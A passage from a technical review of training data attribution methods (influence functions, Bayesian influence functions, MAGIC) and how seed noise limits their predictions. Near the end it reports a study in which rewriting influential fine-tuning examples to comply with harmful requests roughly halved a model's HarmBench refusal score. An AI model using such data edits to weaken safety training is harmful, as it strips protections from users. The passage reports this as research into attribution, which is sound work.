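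βεd can be near 1 in ordinary cases. If the losses are negative log-likelihoods, setting β = N makes P₀ a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. Removing one example means ε = 1/N, so βε = 1, and d = 1 if the probabilities that the two minima assign to z's correct label differ by only a factor of e.

A3 excludes this example by requiring d = 0. Without this requirement, F would contain an extra term εd/2, which is larger than the ε² terms that the theorem compares. That term would be the same for every small shift, so the influence function would still give the best one, but no small shift would approximate P_ε well.

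A3 holds, for example, when the minima differ only by swapped hidden units, because they all give z the same loss. It also holds for the global minima of a network that can fit every training example with zero loss, but the influence function is zero in that case, as before.

Even under A3, removing z can favour some minima over others. Mlodozeniec and colleagues address this in a closing remark on symmetry breaking. As a minimum adjusts to the downweighting, the perturbed loss there falls by a further ½ε²∇ℓᵀH⁺∇ℓ. If this further fall is the same at every global minimum, F is only of order ε³, and influence functions are optimal to second order even among maps that move models between distant minima. They note that this will not hold for general perturbations. For example, with two minima of curvature 1 and gradients on z of 1 and 2, the further falls are 0.5ε² and 2ε². Influence functions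 leave half the models at each minimum, so F = 0.75ε².

### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

The Boltzmann distribution also gives an exact formula for how the mean of a measurement changes, with no need to shift models at all. The mean under P_ε is

E_ε(m) = ∫ m e^(−β(L − εℓ)) dθ / ∫ e^(−β(L − εℓ)) dθ.

Differentiating the numerator at ε = 0 brings down a factor of βℓ and contributes βE(mℓ). Differentiating the denominator contributes −βE(m)E(ℓ). Together they give

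dE(m)/dε = β Cov(m, ℓ).

If models that do badly on z also tend to have a high value of m, downweighting z raises the mean of m. The covariance depends only on the unperturbed distribution, and *Structural Inference* (2025) uses this to study how small language models respond to changes in their data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the relation to reward models, which score other models' answers, and traces it to a result in statistical physics that links a system's response to a small disturbance with its natural fluctuations.

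Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to large neural networks in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* and call the resulting estimate the Bayesian influence function (BIF). Their sign is the opposite of the one here because they consider increasing an example's weight.

The classical formula reappears when the loss has one well-behaved minimum and β is large. The weights are then approximately normal around the minimum, with covariance matrix H⁻¹/β. Replacing m and ℓ with their linear approximations gives Cov(m, ℓ) ≈ ∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ/β, and multiplying by β gives the influence function. The next correction involves the second derivatives of m and ℓ and is smaller by a factor of β.

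In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 100 points, the weight has variance 0.01 at β = 100, and the loss on the outlying point has slope −10. The covariance between the weight and this loss is therefore −0.1, which matches the change in the weight that the influence function predicts when the point is removed.

The formula can describe more than the mean, because m can be any function of the weights. Replacing m with a function that is 1 when the measurement exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise gives the change in the probability of exceeding 2. The derivative of the variance is β Cov((m − E(m))², ℓ). In principle, the formula can achieve the aims of distributional TDA if the Boltzmann distribution matches the distribution over seeds.

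### Movement between minima

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show how the covariance registers movement between two regions of weight space, U and V. They split it into two parts:

Cov(m, ℓ) = (average covariance within the regions) + π_U π_V (m_U − m_V)(ℓ_U − ℓ_V).

Here π_U and π_V are the probabilities of the regions, and the other symbols are the mean values of m and ℓ in each region. In the example with two minima, the last term is ½ × ½ × 1 × d. Multiplying by βε and using βεd = 1 gives a predicted rise in the mean of 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. The true value is 0.73.

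This requires samples from the whole distribution. SGLD started from one trained network may take impractically long to cross the ridge to another minimum, so Kreer and colleagues use a local version instead. It adds a penalty that holds the samples near the trained weights θˢ:

p(θ) ∝ e^(−βL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²).

The local BIF is estimated by running SGLD from θˢ, recording the losses on the training and test examples at each draw, and computing their covariances across draws. If the penalty is strong enough to keep every sample near one minimum, the term for movement between regions disappears. To leading order, the local BIF is then the damped influence function ∇mᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ, with λ = γ/β. Averaging the local BIF over networks trained with different seeds would not restore the missing term, because the average would still contain only covariances within regions.

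The local version has the advantage of being well defined before training has converged. Lee and colleagues used it to track influence during training in a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while the network was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning while the network was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern over time. Removing examples only during the period of peak influence had a larger effect than removing them at other times. These results support using the local BIF to identify when an example matters, but the experiments did not test whether the global version predicts movement between separate minima.

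*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also uses the local BIF during training. It warns against comparing the absolute size of scores from different checkpoints, because each checkpoint's scores are computed under its own local distribution.

### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues compared the local BIF with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained it on 100 random subsets of the data and used a version of the LDS to measure how well each method predicted the losses on 10,000 test images. They repeated this with five seeds and several data sizes. The BIF scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when there was little data and slightly lower, within the margin of error, when there was more. Both consistently beat GradSim, which multiplies the two loss gradients without correcting for curvature.

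The sampling settings for this test were γ = 10,000 and β = 200 in this notation, so λ was 50. In directions where the curvature is much smaller than 50, the leading term of the BIF is close to gradient similarity. The EK-FAC runs used a damping of only 10⁻⁸. The two methods therefore differed greatly in damping as well as in how they handled the Hessian, which makes it hard to attribute the BIF's results on small data sets to its higher-order terms. Kreer and colleagues leave open whether approximation errors explain the difference.

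The scores also varied substantially from seed to seed, but the BIF and EK-FAC had similar scores within each seed. Seed noise would produce this pattern, because each subset had only one retrained model and the noise lowers both methods' scores together.

The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages. The LDS was 0.110 for the BIF, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.13. The BIF's score was the best they found in a wide search over sampling settings. They attribute the gap to immature sampling practice, and in their conference slides they list the choice of settings as an open problem.

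The BIF's clearest advantage is speed on large models when there are few queries. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at the largest sizes. EK-FAC has to fit its approximation to the Hessian before it can score anything, which takes more compute as the model grows. It can reuse that fit for every query, so the BIF's advantage shrinks when there are many. On the ResNet, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF. Retraining the Pythia models would have taken too much compute, so the comparison on them measured speed and memory but not accuracy.

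## What the experiments show about seeds, noise and prediction

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested predicted distributions directly by retraining without the removed data. On the Concrete dataset, they trained 50 networks with three hidden layers, retrained without a random 10% of the examples, and used unrolled differentiation in Algorithm 1 to predict the retrained outputs. Every run had the same number of steps, so removing data did not shorten training. The retrained networks' outputs were closer to the predictions than to the original networks' outputs, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance.

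For the mean, this test is fairly easy to pass, because a predicted shift is more accurate than a prediction of no change whenever it has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. The test also covers only one removed subset.

### Scoring predictions of a distribution

In a more demanding test, a method ranks many removals, and the LDS scores that ranking. Researchers normally estimate each actual effect by averaging over retraining seeds, so the LDS measures how well a method predicts mean influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalise it to a distributional LDS, which can instead compare predicted and actual changes in variance or Wasserstein distances.

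The benchmark used the design described earlier, with 20 random subsets and 50 seeds for each. Some differences between methods did not appear in the mean score. Using the full Hessian instead of separate blocks for each layer's parameters visibly changed only the Wasserstein score. Correcting the scale of EK-FAC could not change its mean score, but it slightly improved its variance and Wasserstein scores. The largest difference was in variance, where only unrolled differentiation captured the changes and influence functions failed to even with the exact Hessian.

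The algebra of variance suggests why. Write s for the predicted shift in a run's measurement m. Across seeds,

Var(m + s) − Var(m) = 2 Cov(m, s) + Var(s).

Suppose m has standard deviation 1 and s has standard deviation 0.1. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance of m + s is 0.11 higher than that of m. If it is −0.5, the variance is 0.09 lower, though the average shift may be the same. Unrolled differentiation uses each run's training path, while influence functions use only its final weights. In networks that have not fully converged, influence function estimates could therefore preserve the average of s but lose how it varies across runs.

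Influence functions can still find some large changes in variance. In a separate demonstration on MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used them to pick training examples whose removal should lower the variance of a measurement while barely moving its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. This is compatible with the benchmark result because they were searching for extreme cases, whereas in the benchmark a method had to rank random subsets whose effects on variance may differ very little. The demonstration was a single successful search, so it doesn't show how often such searches would succeed.

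Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein version as the default for benchmarks, since it takes almost no extra computation once the retrained models exist. But when removing data mostly shifts the mean, the Wasserstein distance is close to the size of that shift, so a method can score well without predicting the spread. Reporting the variance score as well would show whether the method predicts the spread.

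### Leave-one-out and seed noise

Influence functions were designed to predict the effect of removing a single training example, but this is where they have looked worst. Their predictions have often had near-zero correlation with the results of leave-one-out retraining, as in the table from Bae and colleagues above. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the low correlations to seed noise, which a few retraining runs cannot average out.

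Suppose removing some training data shifts the mean by 0.1 standard deviations. With n independent seeds for each dataset, full and reduced, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. It takes 200 seeds per dataset to make the standard error as small as the shift, and 800 to make it half the shift, which gives a two-standard-error result.

The same noise limits the correlation that even a perfect method can achieve. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the observed linear correlation as the noise-free correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance from seed noise divided by the variance of the true effects across removals, and R is the number of retraining runs per removal. For random subsets, the median λ was 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection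 of Wikipedia text. If the standard deviation of single-example effects is 0.1 times that of the seed noise, λ is 100. The table gives the highest correlation to expect from a perfect method.

| Retraining runs per removal | WikiText-2 subsets (λ = 0.39) | CIFAR-10 subsets (λ = 3.43) | Single examples (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
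| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Noise alone could therefore produce the near-zero results. To test whether the noise was hiding a signal, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed four examples from the Concrete dataset, one at a time, and trained 500 networks for each removal and 500 on the full data. They chose the seeds of the original and retrained networks independently. For individual networks, predictions and outcomes were almost uncorrelated. The correlation between the predicted and actual means rose with the number of seeds and approached 90% with several hundred.

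Four examples are a small sample for a correlation. If four pairs of normally distributed numbers are unrelated, their correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so a value of 0.9 or more comes up 5% of the time. The steady rise with more seeds makes a fluke less likely than that, but only for this one small network and test input. The predictions also came from exact unrolled differentiation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude in their conference poster that influence functions can do leave-one-out prediction, which goes further than the experiment.

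A later test, by Li, Le and colleagues (2026) in *LoRIF*, does use influence functions. They adopted the distributional view and trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, using 50 seeds and 50 single-example removals, for a total of 2,550 runs. They paired the runs by seed, so that the model trained on all the data and the models trained with one example missing had the same initial weights and the same batches, except for the gap left by the missing example. Pairing can greatly reduce the computation needed. If paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the number of seeds required in the calculation above falls from 200 to 20.

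Li, Le and colleagues averaged both the influence scores and the measured effects over seeds, then compared them on 487 test passages. The mean rank correlation was 0.36 for one method of compressing the gradients and 0.40 for another. With 50 removals per passage, this is better evidence than four points can give. Both correlations are clearly above zero but far below 90%. Remaining seed noise, compression and the approximate Hessian could each account for part of the gap.

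### Predicting a run with a fixed seed

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions are badly suited to predicting how a particular run would have gone on different data, even when the seed is fixed to remove seed noise. Training can be chaotic, so a small change in the data may lead to a different region of weight space, where a shift calculated around the original minimum no longer applies. With a fixed batch size, removing one example can also change the step at which later examples appear, so the same seed no longer gives the same sequence of batches.

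The evidence comes from data pruning. The researchers trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with ten seeds, then used EK-FAC influence functions to choose 5,000 images whose removal should lower the validation loss. In the fixed-seed version, they used each seed's model to choose its own set of 5,000 images to remove, then retrained with the same seed. In the distributional version, they removed the same set for all ten seeds, chosen by mean influence over the ten models. Both versions improved average test accuracy and validation loss compared with training on all the images, and the shared set improved them more.

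If influence functions predicted individual runs perfectly, a set tailored to each seed should do at least as well as a shared one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are more accurate as a distributional method. But the shared set averages scores from ten models, while each tailored set uses scores from one, and averaging noisy scores helps whatever the scores are used to predict.

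Suppose an example's true effect in a given run is the sum of a part common to all seeds and a part specific to that seed, and the seed-specific part has variance B across examples. A score computed from that run's own model equals the true effect plus an independent estimation error with variance E, so its mean squared error for that run is E. Averaging the scores from ten models, including that run's, keeps only a tenth of the run's seed-specific part but cuts the error variance to a tenth. The average's mean squared error for the same run is 0.9B + 0.1E, so it predicts that run better whenever E is larger than B.

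The pruning result therefore suggests that these influence functions estimate seed-specific effects poorly. It doesn't show that such effects are small, or that a better method couldn't exploit them. A useful control would be to prune each seed's data using scores from one other seed's model. If this worked as well as using the seed's own model, the scores would contain no useful information about the particular run, and the shared set's advantage would come from averaging. The test also used only mean influence, so it doesn't measure the value of predicting variance.

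### Exact derivatives of a single run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the opposite position on seeds. They point out that people often want to know what an example did to the model they actually have. For a random training process, the expected squared error of any prediction splits into two terms:

E[(prediction − outcome)²] = (prediction − mean outcome)² + Var(outcome).

No attribution method can reduce the second term, because it comes from the seed. Fixing the seed removes that term, which makes perfect prediction possible in principle.

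MAGIC stores only a few of the intermediate sets of weights for its backward pass and recomputes the others. Ilyas and Engstrom report that it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each test example. When they removed random 1% subsets, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight-line prediction gets less accurate as the data set moves further from the original.

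These results contradict the claim that fixed-seed prediction is hopeless, but they depend on the retraining setup. MAGIC removes an example by giving it zero weight in its batch, which leaves every other example in place. This avoids the reshuffling in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' argument. The training recipe must also be smooth, meaning doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard recipes are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust them or start the attribution a few hundred steps into training.

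A perfect fixed-seed method would also solve the distributional problem. As Ilyas and Engstrom note, averaging its predictions over seeds gives the mean effect, and the individual predictions would give the rest of the distribution. The reverse doesn't hold, because knowing the distribution isn't enough to predict the result of a particular run.

*MathaMAGICal* tested how far MAGIC's accuracy extends, using language models with 86 million and 152 million weights. The models were trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic in four formats, such as worked examples and single facts like 412 + 6 = 418. For the 152M model, the paper applied MAGIC to four separate 100-step stretches of training, each starting from a saved checkpoint. Retraining each stretch without random 1% subsets gave a median LDS of at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three.

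In full runs of the 86M model, however, the backward derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At 0.45%, it grows by a factor of 1.6 over 100 steps but about 10⁵⁹ over the run's 30,518 steps, which is more than single-precision numbers can hold. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was then only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets each. Capping also makes the derivative inexact, so this is not a clean test of the true derivative. Still, one would expect this kind of growth from chaotic training, and it supports the worry about fixed-seed prediction in long runs.

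Even when scores were accurate for one run, they did not carry over to others. When the experimenters scored the same blocks of text under a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns by type of data did carry over, with worked examples and single facts appearing among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. This resembles the finding on PolyPythia, where the influence of whole domains was stable across seeds.

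If two runs' exact scores have a correlation of 0.09, the seed-specific part of the effects has about ten times the variance of the common part. Averaging exact scores over ten seeds would give a correlation of only about 0.7 with the true mean influence. For single blocks in a model like this one, the mean influence used in distributional attribution is well defined, but it accounts for little of the effect in any given run and takes many seeds to estimate.

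### From scores to changes in behaviour

People who use attribution usually want to change a model, so the choice of examples has to matter when they edit the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this on four open language models with between one and seven billion parameters. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. The researchers used EK-FAC influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples by how strongly they encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and retrained after deleting those examples or doubling their weight.

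Neither intervention reliably beat the same treatment of random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Changing the strength of the reweighting did not produce a consistent trend. Rewriting the selected examples' responses worked much better than either intervention, and better than rewriting random ones. A follow-up tested refusal of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test on which the seven-billion-weight model originally scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and so did deleting those that supposedly harmed it. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples' responses to comply with the requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples.

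Influence functions appear to have found examples that were relevant to the behaviour without predicting what deleting them would do. *Under the Influence* supports this interpretation. It trained GPT-2-type models with and without the text containing a given grammatical pattern or fact, and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

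Several things could explain the weak effects of deletion. Influence functions describe a very small change in weight, and deleting 2.5% of the data is a much larger one. Even in the logistic regression of Li, Zhao and colleagues, where training has a single outcome, rankings from the inverse Hessian became less accurate as the reweighting grew. The scores also targeted the probability of certain written answers, while the evaluation counted how often the model declined. And the retraining runs all used the same data order, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect influence functions to do badly at such fixed-seed comparisons. Averaging over several data orders would show whether deletion had a mean effect.

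Deletion does work in at least one setting closer to what the scores measure. For each of ten test passages, Li, Le and colleagues removed either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked 1% of 232,585 training passages and retrained GPT-2 with three seeds. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text worse, on that test passage. Removing the top 1% raised perplexity by 2.9, and removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.7. Both removals shortened training equally, so the difference between their effects must come from which passages were removed.
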